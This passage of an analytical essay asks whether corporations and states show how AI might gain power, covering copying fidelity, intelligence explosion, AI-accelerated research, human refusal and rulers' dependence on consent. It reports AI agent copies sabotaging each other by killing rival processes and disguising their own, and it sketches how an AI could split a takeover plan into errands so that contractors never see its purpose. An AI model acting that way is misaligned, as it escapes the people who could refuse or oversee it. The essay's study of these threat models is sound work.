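When copying is poor, the gains from competition stop almost at once, however long it lasts. DNA is copied with about one error per hundred million letters in each generation, so a gene with a 3% advantage can take 768 generations to spread and still be intact for the next useful gene to build on. Yudkowsky wrote that even if companies copied themselves that accurately, they would have gone through at most ten generations so far.

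He compared the failure of bad companies to stars burning out. We are more likely to see long-lived stars, but they do not pass their longevity on to new stars, so nobody expects a star to contain intricate machinery for making it last. If half of all firms fail in each generation, ten generations of failures can select at most one possibility in 1,024. So the complicated features of a company, such as its accounting system, must come mostly from the people who designed them.

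One reader objected that firms can copy each other's good ideas without reproducing. Another replied that few American manufacturers had adopted statistical quality control, though it was offered to them from the 1930s to the 1980s. Both were partly right. Toyota's methods eventually spread to other carmakers, and Yudkowsky's count of generations omits such imitation. But Van Nuys shows that an imitator can miss a lot even with full access to the original.

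The result matters to the corporate argument because it implies that corporations have not been through a long process of selection that could have made them expert at gaining power. Software can pass on its characteristics exactly, so the effects of selection among AI systems could accumulate. Selection also requires variation, since there is nothing to select among identical copies. For this reason, Yudkowsky thought that tiny self-copying machines would hardly evolve if engineers followed a proposal from the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, and encrypted the machines' instructions. Any error would then produce nonsense instead of a slightly different machine. AI developers, in contrast, train many versions of a model, keep the best, and copy it as often as they like.

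Self-copying machines might also become dangerous without long evolution. A reader of Yudkowsky's post imagined such machines with a circuit that stops them after a while. A single error that broke the circuit in one machine would let its descendants spread without limit.

### Self-improvement without an explosion

A firm can also improve itself on purpose, which gives the corporate argument another form. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, in which each improvement speeds the next. Organisations already try to improve themselves, as Benthall observed, by hiring analysts and buying computers. Naam's example was the chip maker Intel, where large teams of engineers use computers to design the next generation of processors, which then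 help to design the one after that. If intelligence and the ability to improve it were enough to cause an intelligence explosion, Intel should have undergone one.

Intel's loop produced exponential growth. For decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. But the doublings did not come faster and faster, as an explosion would have required.

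In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) used the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942, to illustrate the difference self-improvement could make. A reaction dies out if *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is below 1. Fermi's reactor reached 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes until he shut it down 28 minutes later. A few of the neutrons come out after a delay, and without that delay the same *k* would have meant a doubling every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky asked what the equivalent number would be for intelligence, if a system used each gain in thinking to get better at thinking.

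In the "fizzle", *k* is below 1. Each improvement takes far more work than the last, so millions of copies of a genius accomplish only a little more than one copy would. In the "combustion", *k* is slightly above 1, as it seems to have been for the world economy. AI speeds up growth gradually, and each system contributes only a tiny part of total progress, a view Yudkowsky attributed roughly to Hanson. In the "explosion", *k* is well above 1. A system rewrites its own software or acquires more computers, and each gain leads to a larger one before anyone has to build a new chip factory.

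Yudkowsky's reason for expecting a larger *k* from AI is also the best reply to Benthall and Naam. People have reinvested the returns from agriculture, science and computers in almost everything except their own brains, because they could not make their neurons faster or their brains bigger. A firm can likewise give its staff better tools and rules, but the staff still think with the same brains. Muehlhauser made this point to Benthall about the size of the skull.

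The effect resembles Amdahl's law. Suppose designing a chip takes 100 days, 50 for engineers' thinking and 50 for computer time. Better chips shorten only the computer time, so even infinitely fast chips would still leave 50 days of work. An AI that designed better AI would also shorten the thinking.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The industry had better computers every year, but it kept up the steady pace of Moore's law only by hiring more and more researchers.

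Sceptics can argue that if each improvement in chips was harder to find than the last, the difficulty may come from the chips themselves, and AI researchers would face it too. They can add that people have greatly improved their thinking through writing and schooling, without redesigning their brains, and that this did not set off an intelligence explosion. An AI would also have fixed constraints, since it would need chips to run on and time to train and test each new version.

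Yudkowsky used evolution to argue that better brains did not become drastically harder to find, since getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admitted that this was "incredibly oversimplified", and engineers may face different difficulties than evolution did.

Both sides can accept what Bloom and colleagues found, because it leaves open whether the difficulty of the problems or the supply of researchers grows faster. The supply of human researchers grows slowly, since each one takes more than twenty years to raise and educate. A sceptic who argues from the history of firms is relying on that slow growth. The history does show that an organisation can invest in its own intelligence without runaway improvement, but it contains no case in which the investment could also multiply the researchers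 or improve their minds.

### What copied workers do now

The supply of artificial workers is growing fast. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Li estimated the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools). At 4.6-fold a year, capacity would grow 18-fold in under two years. The chip industry took more than four decades to increase its research effort that much. The comparison is loose, because the capacity serves every use of AI and an agent is not equivalent to a chip researcher. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (2026), Li and Lynette Bye estimated that the hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models, or billions using cheaper ones.

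A team of copies has already done work that mathematicians expected to take years. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995, and in 2024 mathematicians began a project to rewrite the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a complete Lean version that dozens of copies of one of its models had written in 11 days. It was 13 million lines long, and the human input was mostly occasional instructions about what to do next.

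*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a second attempt with 1,000 copies of a newer model, one leading and the rest helping, without human direction. They finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast as the original team, and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. The job was easier this time because the researchers supplied 59 intermediate milestones and 47 results that the September team had already proved, so the comparison cannot show how much of the speedup came from having more copies. It does show that a company can now assemble a thousand equally skilled workers for a task that lasts little more than a day, whereas General Motors could not reproduce one car plant in five years.

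The more important evidence concerns AI research, because that is where a feedback loop would start. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining how fast the company's models were improving on tasks with clear answers, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the models were improving about twice as fast as before, that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

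Outsiders cannot check all of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though researchers saw signs that it might soon be able to.

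Benthall's premise is much truer now than it was in 2012. A corporation is improving minds that do part of its thinking, and those improvements are feeding back into its work. So far this fits what Yudkowsky calls combustion at least as well as it fits an explosion, since one doubling of speed does not show that the next will come sooner. But Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. The old argument, that firms invest in their own intelligence without causing runaway growth, depended on a limit that these firms are removing.

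Copies of an AI model do not automatically work well together. Anthropic's first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that kept a map of which statements still needed proof. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes teams of 10 to 80 agents that tried to build a computer game. With two older models, the share of agents' work that made it into the shared program fell steeply as the teams grew. Some newer models avoided this mainly by keeping to their own files. The copies also thought alike, and in one early run 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their version of the program.

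Groups of AI agents also had trouble sharing information. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision in which the facts they all knew favored the wrong option, while facts known to only one member favored the right one. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models between 17% and 36%.

Copies share a goal only if somebody gives them the same one. In another of these experiments, three copies of one model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, without knowing about the others. Copies of every model tested began to sabotage each other, killing rival processes and disguising their own. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce. With two older models, most runs either ended when one copy locked the others out or did not end at all.

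## Refusal from within: when an organisation's own members say no

A company cannot copy its staff or be sure that they will do what it wants. Anyone who tried to use a firm against humanity would need people to carry out each step, and those people are part of humanity. Yudkowsky made this point on Arbital, writing that even tobacco companies consist of "humans who might balk at being e.g. turned into paperclips". The human veto is this power of an organisation's own members to refuse, delay, leak or resign. How often people use it depends on what they are asked to do and who else is present.

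### The arithmetic of refusal

Suppose a plan needs *n* people and fails if any of them refuses. If each complies with probability *p*, whatever the others do, the plan goes through with probability pⁿ.

| People needed | Each complies 99% of the time | Each complies 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 12% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.003% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | practically 0 |

On these figures, a large organisation could hardly ever do anything that gave its members even slight qualms. Organisations often do such things, so the calculation must leave something out.

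Refusal is a weaker obstacle when the people who refuse can be replaced. If a plan needs 20 people and its organisers can ask 25, each with an independent 90% chance of agreeing, they have about a 97% chance of finding enough. But replacing people works only if those who refuse keep quiet. If any refusal led to a leak that ended the plan, all 25 would have to agree, and the chance would fall to about 7%. A member who tells the police or a newspaper is therefore a much greater obstacle than one who asks for other duties.

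The calculation also assumes that people decide independently. If all 20 instead do whatever the most respected of them does, and he complies 90% of the time, each person still complies 90% of the time, but the plan now succeeds 90% of the time as well. Most real groups are somewhere between these extremes, because people look to those in charge and to each other before deciding.

The sociologist Granovetter (1978) showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* how much can depend on who moves first. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will. Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first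 person still breaks a window but nobody joins in, although the two crowds are almost identical.

The model covers any yes-or-no choice whose costs depend on how many others make it, and Granovetter's examples included strikes. Refusing an order is similar, since the first officer to disobey may face a court martial and the fiftieth probably will not. If F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or less, and r(t) is the share refusing now, the share refusing at the next step is

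r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and refusal stops spreading when F(r) = r. A hundred officers who would each refuse as soon as one colleague did will all obey if nobody goes first. An organisation's long record of obedience is therefore a poor guide to how close it is to mutiny.

### Refusals in the Soviet Union

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships surrounded the submarine B-59, which carried one nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, was on board. In the best-known account, which Peace News compares with later ones, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, mistook practice depth charges for an attack and ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo. He needed the consent of Arkhipov and the political officer to fire it, and Arkhipov refused.

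Other officers placed the most dangerous moment after the submarine had surfaced. An American plane dazzled Savitsky and fired close to the submarine, and he called for an emergency dive and the nuclear torpedo. A signals officer blocking the narrow stairway delayed him. Arkhipov, still on the conning tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called him back. The National Security Archive (2022), a research group that publishes declassified documents, reported that Savitsky's order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. It also published Arkhipov's only known public talk about the episode, given in 1997, in which he did not mention his own part. None of the officers who told the story had seen the exchange on the tower.

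It is therefore unclear whether Arkhipov refused his consent or corrected a mistake, helped by a blocked stairway. *Peace News* says both may have happened, one after the other. The second account shows why a rule requiring several people's consent can fail. Three officers in the same hot submarine, out of radio contact for two days, had heard the same explosions and could easily have reached the same wrong conclusion. In that account, Arkhipov could correct the mistake because he had seen something on the tower that his captain had missed.

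Stanislav Petrov's case is weaker. He was on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow on 26 September 1983 when the computers reported that the United States had launched five missiles. He was supposed to report an attack to his superiors, but he told them that the system had malfunctioned. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he put the odds that he was right at 50-50 and said that his colleagues, professional soldiers trained to obey, would have raised the alarm.

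Petrov refused to pass on a warning; nobody had ordered him to launch anything. Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, quotes Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russia's nuclear forces, who says that alerts went up the chain automatically and that nobody would have launched because of this one. *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), from the Russian think tank PIR Center, adds that the warning system was still on trial and that details of Petrov's story changed between interviews. His decision probably did not prevent a war, but it shows that a person may break a rule when the facts look wrong. Petrov doubted the alert because he had learned to expect hundreds of missiles in a real attack.

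The refusal with the clearest political effect came in August 1991. Senior Soviet officials, including the head of the KGB and the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, held out in its parliament building while tens of thousands of people gathered around it. On 20 August the KGB's special forces unit, the Alpha Group, received orders to disperse the crowd and storm the building, but its members refused.

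Yeltsin described what followed in an interview reported by Deseret News (1991). The troops were to capture him, or shoot him if he might escape. Superiors called in about 20 commanders one by one and threatened them with court martial and execution, then gathered them all in a gym and tried again. Every commander refused. The attack slipped from 6 p.m. to 8 p.m., then to 10 p.m., 1 a.m. and 3 a.m., and the coup collapsed soon after dawn.

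Yeltsin had reasons to praise the men who had spared him, and other accounts are less heroic. A history of the Soviet military's role, published by RESDAL, a Latin American network for defence research, found no evidence that any general refused when Yazov first explained the plan, or that anybody objected at the meeting to prepare the assault. Pavel Grachev, who commanded the airborne troops, testified that he thought it a "dubious idea" but kept his opinion to himself. In this account, the commanders were willing to send troops into Moscow and balked only at using them, and the size of the crowd, with the threat of great bloodshed, deterred Yazov. Savranskaya (2011), in *The August 1991 Coup in Moscow, 20 Years Later*, gives the army a larger part, writing that key units eventually disobeyed orders. The two explanations are compatible if the crowd led doubtful officers to disobey.

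Thresholds are easy to see in these events. According to the notes to RESDAL's history, the air force chief, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, recalled feeling at the first meeting that he could not safely tell anyone of his unease. He later found that Grachev shared it, and by his account the two agreed not to carry out any order that might do irreparable harm. The attackers were also reluctant to act first. An account from San José State University says that the army waited for the KGB to begin, the KGB waited for the army, and the interior ministry's troops waited for both.

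Principle may have had little to do with the military's refusals during the 1991 Soviet coup. Alexander Golts argued in *The Military's Role in Defeating the Coup* (The Moscow Times, 2011) that officers wanted to be on the winning side and feared taking the blame. The Kremlin had made a scapegoat of the general who broke up a demonstration in Tbilisi in 1989, and the coup plotters would not put their orders in writing. In 1962, Soviet troops had obeyed orders to shoot peaceful demonstrators in Novocherkassk.

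Some KGB staff evaded orders without openly refusing them. In the Associated Press' *25 years on, Russians tell of how they defeated a coup* (2016), a former major recalled that colleagues ordered to arrest reformist lawmakers found someone with a birthday and got drunk, while others called in sick. He explained that drinking on duty could end a career but would not send anyone to prison.

### Obedience in the laboratory

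In experiments at Yale in 1961 and 1962, the psychologist Stanley Milgram tested how far ordinary people would go in obeying orders. An experimenter told each participant to give another person, the "learner", an electric shock for every wrong answer, and to raise the voltage each time, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the most widely quoted result, 26 of 40 participants continued to 450 volts.

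Milgram ran 23 versions, and the results varied enormously. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, put them side by side.

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in another room, does not cry out | 26 of 40 |
| Learner in another room, cries out | 25 of 40 |
| Participant holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Participant reads the questions while someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 |
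| Two fellow participants, both actors, refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves the participant to carry on alone | 9 of 40 |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |

When two colleagues refused first, obedience fell from 25 in 40 people to 4 in 40, as we would expect from Granovetter's model if most people had low thresholds. Obedience rose when somebody else did the unpleasant part of the job. People were also much more willing to hurt a stranger than a friend, although only 20 people took part in that version.

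Across the 21 versions of Milgram's experiment that Haslam and colleagues could combine, 44% of participants went to the end, so most people refused at some point. *Manufacturing Pessimism* argues that Milgram refined his procedure until it produced high compliance, reported the results selectively, and read too much into them. These criticisms are a good reason to distrust any single percentage as a measure of human nature, but they matter less for the differences between versions, which show what makes refusal easier.

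Ethical rules now prevent researchers from fully repeating Milgram's experiment, so they usually stop at 150 volts, the tenth of his 30 switches. In a Polish study covered by Pacific Standard's *Our Ongoing Willingness to Obey Morally Objectionable Orders*, 90% of participants reached that point, compared with 85% in Milgram's experiment. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, found that 36 of 40 participants reached it, compared with 31 of 40 among those who had first taught the learner the material. That difference could be due to chance. Their test was milder than Milgram's because they left out the learner's final demand to be released, and they had also told participants at least three times that they could leave.

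Grzyb and Dolinski reviewed several explanations for obedience, including that people obey because they dread confrontation. In the versions of Milgram's experiment where participants could stop without openly defying the experimenter, only about 11% went to the end on average, compared with 55% where stopping meant a clash. This fits the behaviour of the KGB staff who got drunk. It also suggests that when an organisation makes its members refuse face to face, fewer will refuse than would like to.

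### Reserve Police Battalion 101

Christopher Browning's history *Ordinary Men* (1992) examines obedience with real victims. Reserve Police Battalion 101 had about 500 men, many of them middle-aged reservists from Hamburg with families and ordinary jobs. In July 1942 its commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, had orders to round up the Jews of Józefów, a village in occupied Poland, and shoot everyone except men fit for work. Before they began, he told the battalion that any older men who did not feel up to the task could step out. About a dozen did. The rest spent the day rounding up, guarding and shooting people, and killed about 1,500.

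Trapp protected the men who stepped out. Others dropped out during the day by asking for different duties or slipping away, and Browning estimated that 10 to 20% of those assigned to the firing squads avoided killing in the end. By the simple formula, 500 people who each comply 98% of the time would all comply about once in 24,000 tries. Some of Trapp's men did refuse, but the massacre at Józefów went ahead because he did not need every man. Those who refused had no means to stop the others, and they could not reach anyone who did.

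After Józefów, the battalion's work came to resemble the version of Milgram's experiment in which someone else gave the shocks and 37 participants obeyed. The men shot people again, but they also forced people onto trains to the death camp at Treblinka, where others did the killing. Browning found that these deportations troubled them much less than the shootings. By his count, the battalion shot at least 38,000 people and sent 45,000 to Treblinka.

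Browning put much of this down to conformity, since a man who stepped out was leaving the horrible work to his comrades. Daniel Goldhagen, who studied the same battalion in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996), thought the men killed because they hated Jews and believed the killing was right. If Goldhagen was right, few of them wanted to refuse. Both explanations weaken the case for relying on the human veto to protect outsiders, because an organisation can recruit people who share its aims or teach its members to share them.

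### Five days at OpenAI

Members can also use their veto against the people who are supposed to restrain the organisation. On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board belonged to a non-profit that controlled the company, and its duty was to put the mission of benefiting humanity ahead of investors' profits. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed. Altman returned after five days, and most of the board left.

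The staff overruled the people formally in charge without breaking any law. This was the human veto at its strongest, because they were hard to replace, they could see how many colleagues had signed, and Microsoft's offer meant that they would lose little by leaving. Many also owned stakes in the company, which was about to let them sell shares at a valuation of roughly $86 billion.

Yet the board was the part of OpenAI with the clearest duty to stop the company if its work became dangerous. Whether or not it had good grounds, it could not remove the chief executive against the wishes of the staff. The employees were objecting to a change of leadership and had no objection to building AI. When Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on controlling future AI, resigned the next May and complained publicly that safety had taken second place to products, the company carried on. A few resignations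 by people who wanted more caution had far less effect than a threat to leave from nearly everyone else.

### Which plans the veto stops

The Alpha commanders had to decide about a single recognisable act. They knew what the order meant and when they would have to carry it out, and they could expect to be held responsible for the dead. If a company planned to kill everybody on Earth, its staff would face an even plainer choice, because they and their families would be among the victims.

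Self-interest is not a complete safeguard. Soldiers often obey orders that are likely to kill them, and in *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, another experiment based on Milgram's, nearly all the participants kept pressing the switches even though they expected to receive shocks themselves afterwards. But a shock is a minor harm, and a soldier usually believes that his country will outlive him. A company that planned extinction would struggle to find even 20 people who understood the plan and agreed to it. Asking more people would make exposure more likely, since anyone who refused would have every reason to warn the world. Yudkowsky's reply is convincing for this kind of plan.

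The tobacco companies never had to give such an order, because their staff could see their work as ordinary, and the harm fell on customers, often decades later. Some insiders did rebel, but only after the deception had gone on for four decades. Merrell Williams, who had worked for a law firm that handled Brown & Williamson's files, secretly copied thousands of pages that became public in 1994, and the company's former head of research, Jeffrey Wigand, spoke out on television in 1996.

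A takeover by a corporation would probably look more like the tobacco business than the assault on the Russian parliament. A firm could buy its rivals, lobby for favourable laws and make governments dependent on its products, through work that its staff would consider normal and that might make them rich. A state trying to dominate other countries could likewise ask its soldiers to act against foreigners, one campaign at a time. Members' ability to refuse is therefore a good explanation of why no organisation has tried to exterminate humanity, but a much poorer one of why none has gained lasting control over it.

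An AI that still needed human labour could divide its plans in the same way, by hiring a different contractor for each errand. Only contractors who worked out what the errands were for would have any reason to refuse.

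## Dependence on consent: taxpayers, customers and citizens

An organisation depends on its members, who can refuse orders, and also on the consent, however grudging, of people outside its chain of command. A government needs farmers to grow food and businesses to pay taxes, and a firm needs customers. All of them can withhold what they supply.

### Why the many obey the few

Around 1548 the French law student La Boétie asked why a million people would serve one man with only two eyes and two hands. In *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, he argued that they could free themselves at once, without fighting, by resolving "to serve no more", because a tyrant's spies, soldiers and money all come from his subjects.

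He gave several reasons why people rarely refuse. Those born under a tyrant know nothing else, and rulers distract them with games and with gifts paid for from their own taxes. The main reason was that many people profit from tyranny. Five or six favourites surround the tyrant, six hundred people prosper under them and six thousand under those, until almost as many gain from tyranny as would gain from freedom. This weakens his remedy, because all these people would lose by refusing. The rest would also take a risk, since a farmer who stops paying taxes on his own may lose his farm.

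The Scottish philosopher David Hume took up the puzzle two centuries later in *Of the First Principles of Government*. He argued that the governed always outnumber their governors and so have force on their side, which means that governments rest only on opinion. People obey because they think the government benefits them or has a right to rule. Fear cannot be the original cause, because one man's strength doesn't reach far, and people fear a tyrant because they expect others to obey him. But rulers need some people's good opinion much more than others'. Hume thought a Roman emperor could drive his "harmless subjects" like animals, as long as he led his guards "like men".

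The American political scientist Gene Sharp (1990), in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, divided a ruler's power into authority, the number of people who cooperate, their skills, their habits of obedience, material resources and the ability to punish. Punishment also depends on cooperation, because police have to carry it out and its victims have to fear it. Sharp argued that refusing to cooperate threatens a ruler only when many people do it at once, usually through independent bodies such as unions or churches, and only as far as the ruler needs what they supply.

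Brian Martin, a sympathetic critic, thought Sharp's division of society into rulers and subjects left out too much. Most people in a bureaucracy have both superiors and subordinates, and an economic system can exploit people while giving them a better life than their parents had.

### What a ruler can take

Some withholding needs no organisation, because people who keep less of what they produce tend to produce less. Suppose a country would produce 100 units if nobody paid tax. If the ruler takes a share *t*, let output fall to 100 × (1 − t)ᵉ, where *e* measures how readily people withhold effort. The ruler's revenue is then

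R = t × 100 × (1 − t)ᵉ

which is highest when t = 1/(1 + e).

| Tax rate | Revenue if people withhold readily (e = 1) | Revenue if they can withhold little (e = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 19 |
| 50% | 25 | 42 |
| 80% | 16 | 53 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

When *e* is 1, the ruler does best by taking half. Taking 80% would yield 16 units, because output would fall to 20. When *e* is 0.25, the ruler's best rate is 80%, and it approaches 100% as *e* approaches zero. Being needed is therefore not enough to protect people. Slaveholders needed the people they enslaved, but they used violence to make refusing to work worse than working.

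The ruler also has a reason to make the country richer. At a 50% tax rate he collects half of any extra output, so he will build a road that costs 10 units if it adds more than 20. The economist Mancur Olson used this reasoning to explain why a bandit who settles in one place and robs the same people every year treats them better than one who is passing through. But the ruler won't build a road that costs 10 units and adds 15, even though the country would gain. And if he expects to lose power next year, he has little reason to build anything.

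### How many supporters a ruler needs

In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and colleagues asked how rulers spend the money they raise. In their "selectorate theory", the selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs to stay in power. The leader can reward supporters privately or pay for public goods, such as clean water, that benefit everybody.

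Suppose a ruler has 100 million dollars to spend, and spending it all on clean water would be worth 50 dollars to each inhabitant. If he needs 1,000 supporters, he can give each of them 100,000 dollars, which they would prefer to the water. If he needs 10 million, he can give each only 10 dollars, so they would rather have the water. He should switch from cash to water once he needs more than 2 million supporters. Everyone else then gets clean water too, although he doesn't need their support.

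The size of the selectorate also matters. If the ruler draws his 1,000 supporters from a million candidates, a supporter who defects to a challenger has perhaps one chance in a thousand of joining the new coalition, so a modest reward is enough to keep supporters loyal. La Boétie's five or six favourites, with crowds hoping to replace them, would be an extreme case.

The evidence is less clear than the theory, because large coalitions are mostly found in democracies, which differ from dictatorships in many other ways. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that the book had not controlled properly for democracy, and that many of its results did not hold when they corrected this.

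### When citizens stop cooperating

If rulers depend on consent, mass refusal should sometimes bring them down. Chenoweth and Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) compared campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. About 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan attributed the gap mainly to the larger size of nonviolent campaigns. Many people who would never join a guerrilla army will join a strike or a boycott, and a large movement is more likely to win over officials, business owners and soldiers.

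Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, extended the count to 2019 and found that 51% of nonviolent campaigns and 26% of violent ones succeeded. A campaign counted as a success only if it achieved its goal within a year of its peak.

Critics dispute how researchers classified the campaigns. The Anarchist Library's *Debunking the myths around nonviolent resistance* objects to counting the struggles against apartheid in South Africa and for independence in India as nonviolent successes. It says both drew much of their strength from riots and armed groups. *Reinforcing Criticisms of Civil Resistance* (2021) argues that unarmed violence should be a separate category.

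The list may also leave out failures, because a protest that police crush in a week leaves few traces. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, reproduced the main result but discussed how researchers could have overlooked campaigns by searching where information was easiest to find. For the nonviolent success rate to fall to 26%, the list would have to be missing about 100 failed nonviolent campaigns for every 100 nonviolent campaigns it includes, and no violent ones.

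The statistical analysis has fared worse. In April 2026 Chenoweth and Stephan published corrected tables for the book. Crabtree and Holbein (2026) reported in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* that the book had misstated some results in its own favour and that its findings were unstable under reasonable changes to the analysis. They concluded that the data neither clearly supported a large advantage for nonviolence nor showed that it backfires. Chenoweth and Stephan disagree, and Chenoweth's *Data Projects* page lists their August 2026 paper, *Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong*.

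Whether rulers fall when people stop cooperating matters more to the argument about corporations and states than whether peaceful campaigns beat violent ones. Some rulers clearly have fallen this way. Largely peaceful movements brought down Communist governments in eastern Europe in 1989, and months of protest led to the fall of Omar al-Bashir, the dictator of Sudan, in 2019. It is harder to tell how often refusing to cooperate brings down a strong government rather than one that was already failing.

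Refusal has also become less effective. Chenoweth found that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010, down from about 65% in the 1990s, while the success rate of violent campaigns had fallen to 8%. Governments may have learned to infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence before they have broad support. Chenoweth put more weight on changes in the movements. The average campaign involved 2.7% of the population at its peak in the 1990s but only 1.3% after 2010, and campaigns relied too much on demonstrations and too little on strikes. Sharp's theory suggests that this would matter because a railway strike, for example, takes away something a ruler needs, while a march shows him how many people object.

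Removing a ruler may not give citizens lasting control. Egyptians forced out Hosni Mubarak in 2011, and two years later the army seized power. *Does Nonviolent Action Still Work?* (2026) concludes that mass movements topple dictators but struggle to secure democracy afterwards.

### Rulers who live on oil

A ruler with another source of income needs taxpayers less. In the tax example, a ruler who collects 25 units in tax and has no other income loses all his income in a general strike. If oil brings in another 75, the strike costs him only a quarter of his income, and he can keep paying his police. A ruler whose machines did most of the country's work would have even less to fear from a strike.

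Michael Ross tested this in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that depended more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for wealth and several other factors. He found some support for the ideas that oil revenue lets governments tax lightly and spend generously, which reduces people's demand for a say in government, and that it pays for larger security forces.

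Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that countries with oil might have been undemocratic anyway. They followed countries over much longer periods and found that growing dependence on oil did not generally make a country more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to harm democracy only in the 1970s, when governments took control of it from the foreign companies that had kept much of the profit. If they are right, this is good evidence for the theory of consent, because oil frees a ruler from taxpayers only if the money reaches him.

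A ruler funded by oil still needs the people who pump it. Oil had made the Shah of Iran less dependent on millions of taxpayers but more dependent on some tens of thousands of workers. In autumn 1978, Iranian oil workers went on strike against him. Production fell from nearly 6 million barrels a day to less than 2 million within weeks, and the Shah left the country in January 1979.

### Customers, workers and the company charter

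A firm setting a price faces much the same calculation as a ruler setting a tax, since a higher price brings in more from each sale but loses customers. Customers can also act together. In June 2011, Israelis used Facebook to organise a boycott of cottage cheese, which had become much more expensive since the government lifted price controls in 2006. Igal Hendel, Saul Lach and Yossi Spiegel estimated in *Consumers' Activism* (2017) that demand at the start would have been 30% higher without the boycott. Prices dropped immediately and were still low more than six years later.

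Customers also became more willing to switch products, but this explained only part of the fall in prices. Hendel and colleagues suggested that the firms also cut prices because they feared that the boycott would spread from cheese to their other products, or that the government would bring back price controls.

People can easily go without cottage cheese for a few weeks, but smokers find it much harder to go without cigarettes. In rich countries, a 10% rise in the price of cigarettes cuts sales by only about 4%. Customers' consent was a weak check on the tobacco companies because their product was hard to give up.

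Workers can strike, but Martin pointed out that if a factory's staff all left to set up on their own, the company would usually have little difficulty replacing them. Bridgestone/Firestone hired replacements when workers at its tyre plant in Decatur, Illinois, went on strike in 1994. Alan Krueger and Alexandre Mas found in *Strikes, Scabs, and Tread Separations* (2004) that the plant made unusually many defective tyres when the company was demanding concessions, and again when replacements and returning strikers were working side by side. The company could run the plant without its workers' goodwill, but it made worse tyres and sold them to drivers who had no part in the dispute.

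A company also depends on the public for its legal existence. The law lets it own property and make contracts in its own name, and normally limits shareholders' losses to what they invested. A government that grants these privileges can take them away. In 1998 New York's attorney general went to court to dissolve the Council for Tobacco Research and the Tobacco Institute, which the cigarette companies had used to dispute the evidence against smoking. Both soon closed.

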